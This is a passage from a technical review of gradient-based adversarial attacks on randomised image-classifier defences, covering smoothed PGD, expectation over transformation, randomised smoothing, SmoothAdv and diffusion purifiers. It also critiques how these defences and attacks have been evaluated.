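An l_2 step keeps the proportions between pixels and suffers from noise in a different way. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + V/(m\|\mu\|_2^2)}}$$

where V is the variance of a single copy's gradient, summed over all pixels, and μ is now the whole mean gradient. If every pixel had the ripple's ratio of 3.5, the cosine would be 0.75 with 16 copies and 0.94 with 100. A few extremely noisy pixels can dominate V and spoil the whole direction. Signed steps cope better with that case, as Bernstein and colleagues point out, because a noisy pixel moves no farther than any other.

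An attacker can check how noisy the gradient estimate is without computing extra gradients by splitting the m copies into two halves and comparing their average gradients. If the two averages point in nearly unrelated directions, the step is mostly noise.

### More samples or more steps?

An attack can spend a fixed number of gradients on a few reliable steps or many unreliable ones.

In the ripple example, an attack that started at x = 0 and took steps of 0.05 succeeded once it reached x = 0.4. With noisy gradients, the search sometimes steps back, so the number of steps varies. On average it needs:

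| Copies per step | Steps | Total gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 61 |
| 16 | 11 | 173 |
| 100 | 8 | 807 |

Using one random sample per step takes by far the least computation. The individual steps are noisy, but on average they move the search in the right direction, and the search needs to reach the target only once.

An image is harder because thousands of pixels must have good values at the same time. Suppose each pixel had its own independent ripple and its best value was at the edge of its range. With one copy per step, a pixel that had reached the edge would keep leaving it, and its average distance from the edge would be about 0.17, compared with 0.009 for 16 copies. Shortening the one-copy steps to 0.01 would reduce the average to about 0.03, but covering a distance of 0.4 would then take about 310 gradients, more than the 16-copy search used. Using few copies is therefore an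 efficient way to cover distance, but finishing precisely requires more copies or smaller steps.

The theory for convex problems also favours few copies. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* analyses a method that averages gradients at m randomly shifted points and gradually reduces the size of the shifts. After T steps, its expected error is at most

$$\frac{10KR\,d^{1/4}}{T} + \frac{5KR}{\sqrt{Tm}}$$

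where K limits how fast the function can change, R measures the distance from the start to the solution, and d is the number of variables. The second term depends only on the total number of gradients, so grouping them differently doesn't change it. The first depends only on the number of steps. Extra copies therefore help until m reaches about T/√d, and after that the first term dominates. For d = 3,072, the limit is about 2 copies for 100 steps and 18 for 1,000.

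The same work tests this on a regression problem. The table below shows how many steps the method needed to reach a fixed accuracy in 1,600 dimensions. The last column multiplies the number of steps by m.

| Gradients averaged per step | Steps | Total gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,610 | 1,610 |
| 5 | 449 | 2,245 |
| 20 | 252 | 5,030 |
| 100 | 191 | 19,110 |
| 10,000 | 164 | 1,640,000 |

In an experiment in *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization*, going from 100 to 10,000 gradients per step saved only 27 steps. Part of the noise in the experiment came from picking random data points, which an attack on one image doesn't do. A network's loss also isn't convex, so the paper is only a rough guide to attacks.

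In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) reran published attacks that had averaged many gradient samples per step, this time with one sample per step, more steps and usually a smaller step size.

| Target | Steps × samples | Success | Steps × samples | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotation of the image | 10 × 5 | 100% | 50 × 1 | 100% |
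| k-winners-take-all network | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 × 1 | 98.4% |
| Detector based on Gaussian noise | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 × 1 | 96.1% |

They chose the rotation settings themselves, as a case study. The k-winners-take-all network is the closest match to smoothed PGD, because the network is deterministic and the attack adds the Gaussian noise. The 1,000 samples are a simplification, since the original attack increased the number from 100 to 20,000 during the run. In the other two rows, both versions compute the same number of gradients.

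Gao and colleagues attribute the results to an "implicit expectation across iterations". If the steps are small, the image barely changes over 40 of them, so the errors in the gradient estimates partly cancel, much as they would in an average of 40 copies. The researchers didn't tune the step size further for the detector, and doing so might have narrowed the remaining gap of 3.9 points.

Momentum also reduces variance by averaging. Suppose each update keeps 90% of the running average and adds 10% of the new gradient. If the gradient stays the same along the path, this reduces the variance as much as averaging 19 copies, without computing extra gradients. If the gradient changes, the old values bias the estimate.

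Wu and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, but their experiment measures how much smoothing helps transfer, not how many noisy copies each step needs. They allowed 100 gradients per image and used them for either 100 ordinary steps without noise or 5 steps that each averaged the gradients of 20 noisy copies. Adversarial examples from one ImageNet network fooled a second network 50.1% of the time with the ordinary steps and 80.6% with the averaged ones. Testing whether 20 copies per step are better than one would also require a run of 100 steps with one noisy copy each.

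Another way to use the budget is to run the whole attack several times. For models with random outputs, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends averaging n gradients within a single attack rather than averaging the results of n failed attacks. This doesn't contradict the results of Gao and colleagues, because information accumulates across the steps of one long run but not across separate runs.

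The number of gradients can also be a misleading guide to running time, because steps must run one after another, while a graphics processor can handle all m copies at once if they fit in its memory. The supplement to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* notes that this advantage disappears when the attacker is already filling the memory with different images. The attack on randomised defences in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reached that limit. It improved substantially when the number of samples rose from one to five, but using ten improved it little further and took much longer.

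The point at which more samples stop helping also depends on the attacker's perturbation budget ε. *DRIFT* (2025) attacked its own random defence with 10 and then 20 samples per step. The increase to 20 lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.06 percentage points at ε = 1/255 and 6.34 points at ε = 8/255.

### Fresh noise or fixed noise?

The attack can draw new noise at every step, as WT-PGD does, or draw m noise vectors once and reuse them. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) reused them at every step of the attacks they ran during training.

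With fixed noise, the attack climbs an ordinary function that no longer changes:

$$\hat L(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m L(x+\eta_i)$$

The gradient of $\hat L$ is exact, but $\hat L$ differs from the true smoothed loss, and taking more steps doesn't remove the difference. In the ripple example, averaging 16 shifted copies leaves a ripple with the same spacing and typically 25% of its original height, compared with 4% in the true smoothed loss. About half of all draws of 16 copies leave some points with a negative slope, where the search can get stuck, compared with about 3% of draws of 100 copies.

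If the search steps the wrong way from some point, fresh noise gives it an independent chance of stepping correctly the next time it reaches that point, whereas with fixed noise it makes the same mistake every time.

But fixed noise makes it easier to compare losses. Auto-PGD decides when to shorten its steps by counting how often the loss has risen, and fresh noise can make the loss appear to rise or fall when the smoothed loss hasn't changed. Using the same noise at two points cancels much of that error. For a similar reason, *DRIFT* shares its random draws between the attacks it compares.

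The search can also overfit to fixed noise by finding a point where the loss is high for those m copies and lower for new ones. Anyone reporting the smoothed loss should therefore recompute it with fresh noise. If the target is an ordinary classifier, overfitting can make an attack fail but can't make a failed attack look successful, because the attacker checks the result on the image without noise.

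### Estimating the gradient from loss values

The methods so far require the network's gradients. It is also possible to estimate the gradient of the smoothed loss from loss values alone. In the integral that defines the smoothed loss, x appears only inside the Gaussian, so we can differentiate the Gaussian and leave L alone:

$$\nabla L_\sigma(x) = \int L(u)\,\frac{u-x}{\sigma^2}\,k_\sigma(x-u)\,du = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\eta\, L(x+\eta)]}{\sigma^2}$$

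The estimate weights each noise vector by the loss it produces, so directions that raise the loss outweigh directions that lower it. The identity behind this estimate is called Stein's lemma.

This formula gives a very noisy estimate when used directly. If the loss is 1 everywhere, the true gradient is zero, but each sample still returns η/σ². The variance summed over all pixel values is d/σ², or about 1.2 million for a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.05.

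Evaluating the loss on both sides of x removes this problem:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+\eta) - L(x-\eta)}{2\sigma^2}\,\eta$$

Since η and −η are equally likely, the mean stays the same, and any constant in the loss cancels. The remaining noise comes from the choice of direction. Take a linear loss with gradient g, and write u = η/σ. The estimate is then u(g · u). If we choose axes so that g lies along the first one, its squared length is

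$$\|g\|_2^2\; u_1^2\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_d^2)$$

For standard Gaussian numbers, $u_1^4$ has mean 3 and each of the other d − 1 products has mean 1, so the expected squared length is $(d+2)\|g\|_2^2$. Subtracting the squared length of the mean gives the total variance of one pair:

$$(d+1)\,\|g\|_2^2$$

The estimate that averages gradients has no variance on this loss. For a CIFAR-10 image, the value-based estimate needs 3,073 pairs, or 6,146 runs of the network, to make its typical error as small as the length of the gradient. With 16 pairs, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 0.07.

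Nesterov (2011) studied such estimates in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, which he later expanded with Vladimir Spokoiny. He showed that the expected squared length is at most $(d+4)\|g\|_2^2$ when the two points are very close together, a bound near the exact value above. He concluded that convex optimisation with random directions usually takes at most d times as many steps as with gradients. He noted that automatic differentiation can compute a whole gradient with at most about four times the computation needed for one function value. An attacker who can use backpropagation therefore has little reason to use random estimates instead when the loss is smooth.

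Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) showed in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* that this extra computation is close to unavoidable. With two function values per sample, their method's error after a given number of steps is about √d times as large as with full gradients. Errors in these methods are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so matching the accuracy of full gradients takes about d times as many steps. They proved that no method limited to such pairs of values can do much better in the worst case.

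Salman and colleagues tried the unpaired estimate against classifiers that average their predictions over Gaussian noise. They liked that it was unbiased and saved memory, but found the attack "quite weak" and suspected that the variance was too high. The calculation for a constant loss supports their suspicion. When a classifier gives the true class a probability near 1, the unpaired estimate has the same kind of noise as it does for a constant loss of 1. Pairing would remove much of this noise, but the variance that grows with d would remain.

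Black-box attackers can't compute gradients, so they need extra queries to the model. One such attack, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), changes one pixel at a time and estimates the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel from the difference between two loss values. Eustratiadis and colleagues smoothed ZOO by averaging its updates over noisy copies of the image. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the robust accuracy of six defences by 5.7 to 15.1 percentage points more than ZOO alone, but required more queries.

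### Where averaged gradients miss the slope

Even for an attacker with full access, value-based estimates have the advantage that they can detect a jump in the loss that averaged gradients miss. Suppose the loss is 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, and a noisy copy of x has zero probability of landing exactly there. The averaged gradient is therefore zero for any m.

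Yet the smoothed loss does have a slope. It equals the probability that x + η is positive, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. At x = 0 with σ = 0.05, the slope is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} = 7.98$$

The value-based estimator has exactly this mean. The slope estimate from a single pair has a standard deviation of about 6, and averaging 16 pairs reduces it to about 1.5.

The averaged gradient can also point the wrong way. For example, if a loss falls with a slope of −1 but jumps up by 0.2 at every multiple of 0.1, it rises by 1 per unit over longer distances. The gradient is −1 at every noisy copy, so the average is −1 with no sampling error, and the attack moves in the wrong direction at every step. The smoothed slope at σ = 0.05 is between 0.97 and 1.03, and the value-based estimator approximates it given enough samples.

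This works only if the noise can reach a jump. If the only jump is four standard deviations away, only about one noisy copy in 32,000 crosses it, and almost every pair returns zero.

Jumps matter in practice because some defences create them. A k-winners-take-all network keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch one value off and another on. WT-PGD, which averages gradients, still lowered the accuracy of such a network, so the slopes between the jumps must have been informative enough for the attack to make progress.

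### What the 2022 error bound covers

Eustratiadis and colleagues support their attack with a theorem about sampling error. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, then with probability at least 1 − p,

$$|\hat L(x) - L_\sigma(x)| \le K\sigma\sqrt{\frac{4d\ln(1/p)}{m}} + \frac{2K\ln(1/p)}{3m}$$

The theorem is about the value of the smoothed loss, but WT-PGD uses only the gradient, whose estimate can be far less accurate. In the ripple example with 16 copies, the standard error is about 0.02 for the loss and 0.88 for the slope, and the estimated slope has the wrong sign 13% of the time.

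Even for loss values, the bound is too loose to be useful at the paper's settings. With d = 3,072, σ = 0.05, m = 16 and p = 0.05, it allows an error of about 2.5K, while an attack with a budget of 8/255 can change the loss by at most 1.74K.

The proof also has a gap. It uses an inequality for variables confined to a fixed interval, and assumes that the losses at the noisy copies differ by at most K. This would be true if the copies were never more than one unit apart, but Gaussian noise can put them any distance apart, and at these settings two copies are typically 3.9 units apart.

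A standard result about Gaussian noise repairs the argument and gives a much smaller bound:

$$|\hat L(x) - L_\sigma(x)| \le K\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/p)}{m}}$$

At the same settings this is 0.034K and doesn't depend on the number of pixels. So the theorem's conclusion holds there, even though its proof doesn't establish it.

Under the same assumption, no gradient is longer than K, so the root-mean-square error of the averaged gradient is at most K/√m, or K/4 with 16 copies. This bound limits the length of the error but not how many components of the averaged gradient have the wrong sign. If the true smoothed gradient is much shorter than K/4, the error can be larger than the gradient.

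All of these bounds require a continuous loss, so they don't apply to the k-winners-take-all network. They probably don't apply to Anti-Adversaries either, another of the six defences, because Eustratiadis and colleagues say its added layer makes the loss discontinuous. Eustratiadis and colleagues tried values of m from 1 to 32 on the random defences and chose 16 because they saw little improvement beyond it.

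## How is a model attacked when its own output is random?

In smoothed PGD, the attacker adds noise only to help choose a direction. The model itself is fixed, so a single run on the attacked image without noise shows whether the attack worked. Some defences make the model's output random by resizing each image by a random amount, switching off random parts of the network, or adding Gaussian noise before classifying. The same image can then get different labels on different runs.

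Attackers can choose the scale of their own noise or use none, but they cannot control the model's noise. In the usual white-box setting, they know the distribution the model draws from but not the next draw, so the perturbation must work on draws they have not seen. Averaging is simpler in one respect when the model is random, because it avoids the bias introduced by smoothing a fixed loss. The attacker's aim is already to change the model's average behaviour.

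### Expectation over transformation

Write t for one draw of the model's randomness and L(x + δ; t) for the loss it produces. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a perturbation that raises the average loss over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attack samples m draws at each step and uses

$$g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \nabla L(x+\delta;\, t_i)$$

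in place of PGD's single gradient. Athalye and colleagues write the average over the model's output probabilities instead of its losses, a difference that turns out to matter for randomised smoothing.

Much of a single gradient may apply only to the random draw that produced it. Suppose a model uses one of two networks, chosen at random for each query, and the gradients for two pixels are (4, 1) under one network and (−4, 1) under the other. The average is (0, 1), so brightening the second pixel raises the loss under both networks. An l_2 step along either single gradient mostly changes the first pixel, which raises the loss under one network but lowers it under the other. Such a step raises the average loss only 24% as much as a step of the same length along the average gradient. Taking more steps also helps, because the changes to the first pixel tend to cancel.

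Randomness also complicates the definition of success. PGD normally stops at the first misclassification. If a random model misclassifies an untouched image 5% of the time, checking its prediction at each of 100 steps will find at least one error 99.4% of the time, even if the perturbation has no effect. The attacker therefore has to choose a perturbation and test it again with fresh random draws. Athalye and colleagues required the model to be wrong ten times out of ten. This strict test excludes chance errors, but a perturbation that works 90% of the time passes it only 35% of the time. The error rate over many fresh draws is more informative than either rule.

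### Three random defences from 2018

One of the defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked resizes an ImageNet picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it at a random position to 331, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its designers had tried an attack on a small fixed set of them, which left 32.8% accuracy on images the model originally got right. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". But EOT only needs a sample of the combinations, because the error of an average depends on the number of draws and their spread, not on how many possibilities exist. By using fresh draws at each step, the EOT attack avoided overfitting to a fixed set, as the earlier attack had, and reduced accuracy to 0.0% at an l_∞ budget of 0.031. It reached its chosen target class on every image, even under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

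Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets some values inside the network to zero. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, accuracy at the larger budget was still below 10%. Averaging doesn't fully explain these results, because the designers had tested their defence only with a single gradient step, and Athalye and colleagues also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode.

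The third defence rebuilds each image, either by deleting random pixels and filling them in or by replacing patches with similar patches from clean images. Its designers reported over 60% accuracy for their strongest versions and thought it crucial that attackers couldn't see the random choices. These operations also have no useful derivative, so the attack combined EOT with BPDA, which replaces them with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

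### Randomised smoothing

Those defences used randomness to make attacks harder. Randomised smoothing uses it to obtain a proof. It starts with an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier, and outputs the class that f predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here σ belongs to the defender, and an attacker has to use the same value to estimate what g will do.

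Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an l_2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer. The most common class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, while $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. If σ = 0.5 and the two classes get 90% and 10% of the predictions, the guaranteed radius is 0.64. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier.

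Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the deployed classifier takes a vote over n noisy copies and abstains if the result is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. The guarantee covers g but not this vote. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker inside the radius can still make the classifier abstain by bringing the two leading classes close to a tie.

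Evaluators can compare the proof's lower bound on robust accuracy with the upper bound from an attack. A stronger attack narrows the gap between the two bounds.

### Average loss or loss of the average?

Let p stand for the probability that the base network gives the true class on one noisy copy, x + δ + η. Two natural objectives for an attack are the average of the losses and the loss of the average probability:

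$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p] \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log \mathbb{E}[p]$$

Cohen and colleagues maximised the average loss, using 20 PGD steps and 1,000 noisy copies per step. They acknowledged that this wasn't the objective an attacker cares about and left it to others to develop effective attacks. Salman and colleagues instead maximised the loss of the average probability, in an attack they call SmoothAdv.

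Since −log is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}[p]$$

with equality only if p is the same on essentially every noisy copy. The gap can be large enough to reverse which perturbation looks better. The table compares two perturbations in a problem with two classes.

| Value of p on the noisy copies | Average loss | Loss of the average | Votes for the true class |
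|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 90% of copies, 10⁻⁹ on the other 10% | 2.17 | 0.21 | 90% |
| 0.4 on every copy | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |

The average loss is higher for the first perturbation because a few copies are badly wrong, even though the smoothed classifier's prediction is still correct. The loss of the average is higher for the second perturbation, which changes the prediction.

The gradients show why. Write ℓ = −log p for the loss on one copy. Then

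$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla \ell], \qquad \nabla\big(-\log \mathbb{E}[p]\big) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p\,\nabla \ell]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

The first formula weights all copies equally, so it can keep pushing copies that the attack has already fooled. The second weights each copy by p, so those copies hardly count and the step concentrates on copies that still support the true class.

Cohen and colleagues use the same inequality to justify training the base classifier with ordinary cross-entropy on noisy images. This training lowers the larger quantity, which also lowers the smaller one, but an attacker who raises the larger quantity isn't guaranteed to raise the smaller one.

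The loss of the average follows the smoothed classifier's decision more closely, but not perfectly, because the classifier counts each copy's vote regardless of confidence. Suppose there are two classes, and p is 0.51 on 60% of copies and 0.01 on the rest. The average is 0.31, so the attack looks successful, but the true class still wins the vote. Multiplying the logits by a large constant before the softmax would bring the probabilities closer to votes. Salman and colleagues suggest this but do not test it, and they warn that it makes the optimisation harder.

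### Where the bias comes from

With m noisy copies, SmoothAdv replaces the expectation with a sample average and differentiates

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m p_i\right)$$

Jensen's inequality also applies to the sample average, so the estimated loss is too high on average. Suppose p is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The loss, −log p, is 0.693 at the average p of 0.5, but the average of the two losses is 1.204.

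| Copies (m) | Expected value of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.204 |
| 4 | 0.801 |
| 16 | 0.714 |
| 128 | 0.696 |
| Unlimited | 0.693 |

With one copy, the estimate's expected value is the average loss. More copies move it closer to the intended objective, and the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of copies.

The gradient estimate is biased too. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, say that they know of no unbiased one for this loss. But dropping the logarithm doesn't change which perturbation is best, and the average of the gradients ∇p is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of E[p]. SmoothAdv's estimate is that average with its sign reversed, divided by the average of the $p_i$. The division changes only the estimate's length, which PGD's l_2 and signed steps discard, so this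 bias doesn't affect the step.

Discarding the gradient's length causes a different problem when m is small. With one copy, the weight p only rescales the gradient, so normalising the step removes its effect. The two objectives then give identical steps, however many the attack takes. Taking more steps with one sample each worked well against several other random defences, as the previous section described, but here it loses the weighting that made SmoothAdv's objective better. Unnormalised steps along the gradient of p would keep that weighting.

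Kaur and colleagues avoided the biased estimate by raising the target class's average logit. They used 300 steps to turn pictures into recognisable members of another class, and saw little difference between using 20 noisy copies per step and using 75. They judged this by how the pictures looked, with l_2 perturbations of up to 40, so it is weak evidence of how many copies an attack with a small perturbation needs.

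### How many copies did SmoothAdv need?

Salman and colleagues ran 20 steps of SmoothAdv on the CIFAR-10 models of Cohen and colleagues, with between 1 and 128 noisy copies per step. With one copy, the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD run on the base classifier without noise. Adding copies made it stronger and narrowed the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. They saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128 copies, which is far more than the 16 WT-PGD uses against ordinary networks. The lost weighting may be part of the reason, but Salman and colleagues didn't separate its effect from sampling error.

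When the defender uses more noisy copies of the input in the vote, the smoothed classifier abstains less often and its measured accuracy under the same attack rises. Two evaluations that differ only in the number of copies can therefore produce different robust accuracies.

They also used the attack in training. For each image, they computed an adversarial example for the smoothed classifier, added Gaussian noise to it, and trained the base network on the result. The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least r.

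| l_2 radius r | Cohen and colleagues | SmoothAdv training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2. The guarantee doesn't depend on the strength of the attack used in training, because the certification procedure is the same for any trained network. Even weak attacks helped on ImageNet, where training used one copy and one or two steps, though CIFAR-10 models trained with more copies tended to do better.

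Each figure comes from the best model at that radius, and Salman and colleagues had many more models to choose from. This selection could add a point or two on 10,000 test images, but hardly 11 to 16. A second comparison doesn't depend on how tight the certificates are. On CIFAR-10, the new models' certified accuracy was higher than the old models' accuracy under SmoothAdv. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the new models were more robust. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier produced lower certified accuracy, presumably because it prepares the network for attacked images without the noise that the smoothed classifier adds.

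### Diffusion models as purifiers

Many recent random defences use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. The defence adds noise to an incoming image, cleans it with the diffusion model, and classifies the result. The cleaning is meant to remove any adversarial perturbation along with the noise.

DiffPure, an early diffusion-based defence, reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), later experiments showed that such gains had been overestimated. *NADD* (2026) mentions that a memory-saving way of computing gradients through the diffusion steps can make a defence look stronger than it is.

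*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) calls PGD with EOT the "golden standard" for testing these defences. That paper averages 20 gradients per step, as do *Divide and Conquer* (2025), *AMRM-Pure* (2026) and *TARO* (2026). *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) averages eight per step on audio recordings.

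| Evaluation | Steps | Samples per step | Gradients per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Divide and Conquer*, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
| *AMRM-Pure* | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
| *Sample-Specific Noise Injection*, ImageNet | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| *TARO*, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification*, audio | 20 | 8 | 160 |

Studies agree on 20 more because they share a protocol than because evidence shows that 20 is enough, and computing time explains most of the smaller numbers. The audio evaluation left out one defence altogether because each run required three passes through the diffusion model. *DRIFT* measured about 17 seconds for DiffPure to process one ImageNet picture. At that speed, 400 runs take nearly two hours per picture, without counting the gradients, and 512 pictures, a common size for these tests, would take 40 days one at a time. With only 512 pictures, a robust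 accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so small differences between purifiers mean little.

Athalye and colleagues warned against limits of this kind in 2018, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. *TARO* reports 88.56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 15 points above the top network in the RobustBench ranking. Its attack took only 20 steps and approximated the gradient through the purifier with a single step, so a longer attack with exact gradients might well lower that figure.

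Attacks that ignore the purifier are even less informative. *DRIFT* reports that DiffPure kept 65.43% accuracy on ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, against PGD computed on the classifier alone, but 36.43% against PGD with EOT through the whole system. The second attack both takes the purifier into account and averages over its randomness, so the 29-point difference doesn't show how much the averaging contributed.

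Random outputs also make the measured accuracy unstable. In *Keep It Real* (2025), accuracy under an attack on a diffusion purifier kept fluctuating after it had stopped falling. It averaged 28.1% between steps 50 and 100, with a minimum of 21.9%. The average is the fairer figure because the minimum is partly due to chance. The attack took two days on two data-centre graphics processors.

*DRIFT* proposes a defence against EOT that takes less computation. It passes the image through small random filters and trains them so that their gradients point in different directions. Under an adaptive attack on ImageNet, a version of the defence kept 53.78% accuracy with the training terms that separate the gradients and 3.70% without them. When the gradients differ between draws, their average is smaller relative to their spread, so an attacker needs more samples to estimate it. But the defence has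 only four filters, so if the model applies one at a time, an attacker could run all four at every step and compute the average exactly.

The number of samples needed varies between purifiers, so an evaluator can only increase the samples and the steps until robust accuracy stops falling, and publish the accuracy at each setting.

### When the noise comes from the channel

The randomness in a radio receiver comes from unavoidable noise rather than a deliberate defence. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* studies a system that sends each message as a string of +1s and −1s. The channel adds Gaussian noise z, and a neural network recovers the message from the noisy signal. The attacker adds a perturbation δ that is at most 0.1% as long as the received signal.

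The attacker adds Gaussian noise V, separate from the channel noise z, to smooth the loss, because the decoder contains hard operations such as taking the sign of each received value. When the attack targets a single message, the attacker sees a received signal that already includes z, so z is fixed and the attacker averages only over V. A universal attack must find one δ that works for many messages, so it must also average over z, which amounts to EOT over the channel.

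The table shows results for one neural decoder, CrossMPT, with a short code of 49 values at the lowest noise level tested.

| Perturbation | Messages decoded wrongly |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 50,000 |
| Random, same length | 1 in 9,800 |
| Universal, by gradient ascent | 1 in 640 |
| Chosen for each message, one step | 1 in 170 |
| Chosen for each message, PGD | 1 in 26 |

On a longer code, perturbations computed against another neural decoder raised CrossMPT's error rate from 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 55. The same perturbations raised a traditional decoder's error rate only from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 10,000. They transfer poorly to the traditional decoder, but an attack designed for it might do better.

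The theorem behind randomised smoothing can check the universal result, since Gaussian channel noise plays the same role as the defender's noise. In a form that Salman and colleagues prove, it says that a fixed perturbation can raise an error rate from $q_0$ to $q_\delta$ only if

$$\Phi^{-1}(q_\delta) \;\le\; \Phi^{-1}(q_0) + \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}$$

At this noise level, σ is about 0.51 and the received signal is about 7.8 long, so the budget allows a perturbation about 0.008 long. With any decoder, that could raise the error rate from 1 in 50,000 to at most about 1 in 47,000. An error rate of 1 in 640 would need a perturbation about 7% as long as the signal. The study also describes its budget as a thousandth of the signal's energy, which would allow a perturbation 3.2% as long as the signal, but even that could raise the error rate to no more than 1 in 6,700. Either the universal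 perturbations were larger than stated, or the rows of the table come from different conditions. The limit doesn't apply to perturbations chosen for each message, because the attacker picks those after seeing the noise, so the error rate of 1 in 26 could be correct at the stated budget.

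## When does smoothing make an attack stronger?

Averaging gradients over noise should strengthen PGD when small ripples in the loss give its steps poor directions, but it should waste computation when the loss is already smooth. In 2022 Eustratiadis and colleagues tested the first case by attacking six defences they had picked because plots of the loss looked rough.

Four of the six defences add Gaussian noise inside the network. Parametric noise injection learns the strength of the noise, and Learn2Perturb extends this by learning a separate strength for each parameter. SE-SNN adds noise only in the second-to-last layer. Weight-covariance alignment (WCA), which Eustratiadis and colleagues had themselves proposed a year earlier, uses noise that is correlated across channels. The other two defences, k-winners-take-all and Anti-Adversaries, are deterministic. Anti-Adversaries puts an extra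 layer in front of the classifier.

Every attack had an l_∞ budget of 8/255 and a step size of 0.01. The smoothed attack, WT-PGD, averaged over 16 noisy copies per step with σ = 0.05. Against the random defences, it also ran each copy through 16 draws of the model's own noise. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | Smoothed, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed, 100 steps |
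|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric noise injection | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Anti-Adversaries | 63.2% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |

The test was repeated on CIFAR-100 with two sizes of network, and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with full-size pictures. With the number of steps held equal, smoothing lowered robust accuracy in all 48 comparisons, by 0.7 to 28.2 percentage points.

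The smallest drops in accuracy may be noise. In one CIFAR-100 test of SE-SNN, accuracy was 44.6% under 10 steps of ordinary PGD and 46.0% under 100 steps, although a longer attack should be at least as strong. A difference of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that one attack is stronger than another. In the last two columns of the table, the effect of smoothing on SE-SNN, and perhaps on Learn2Perturb, is that small.

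### Counting the gradients

Equal steps are not equal work. The number of gradients per image is the number of steps, times the noisy copies per step, times the model draws per copy:

| Attack | Deterministic defence | Random defence |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 10 or 160 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 100 or 1,600 |
| Smoothed, 10 steps | 160 | 2,560 |
| Smoothed, 100 steps | 1,600 | 25,600 |

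The last column has two figures for PGD because the paper doesn't state whether the ordinary attack averaged over the model's noise (EOT). It probably did. Eustratiadis and colleagues separately ran ten-step PGD with and without 16 EOT samples, and for all four random defences the main table's figures are closer to the results with EOT.

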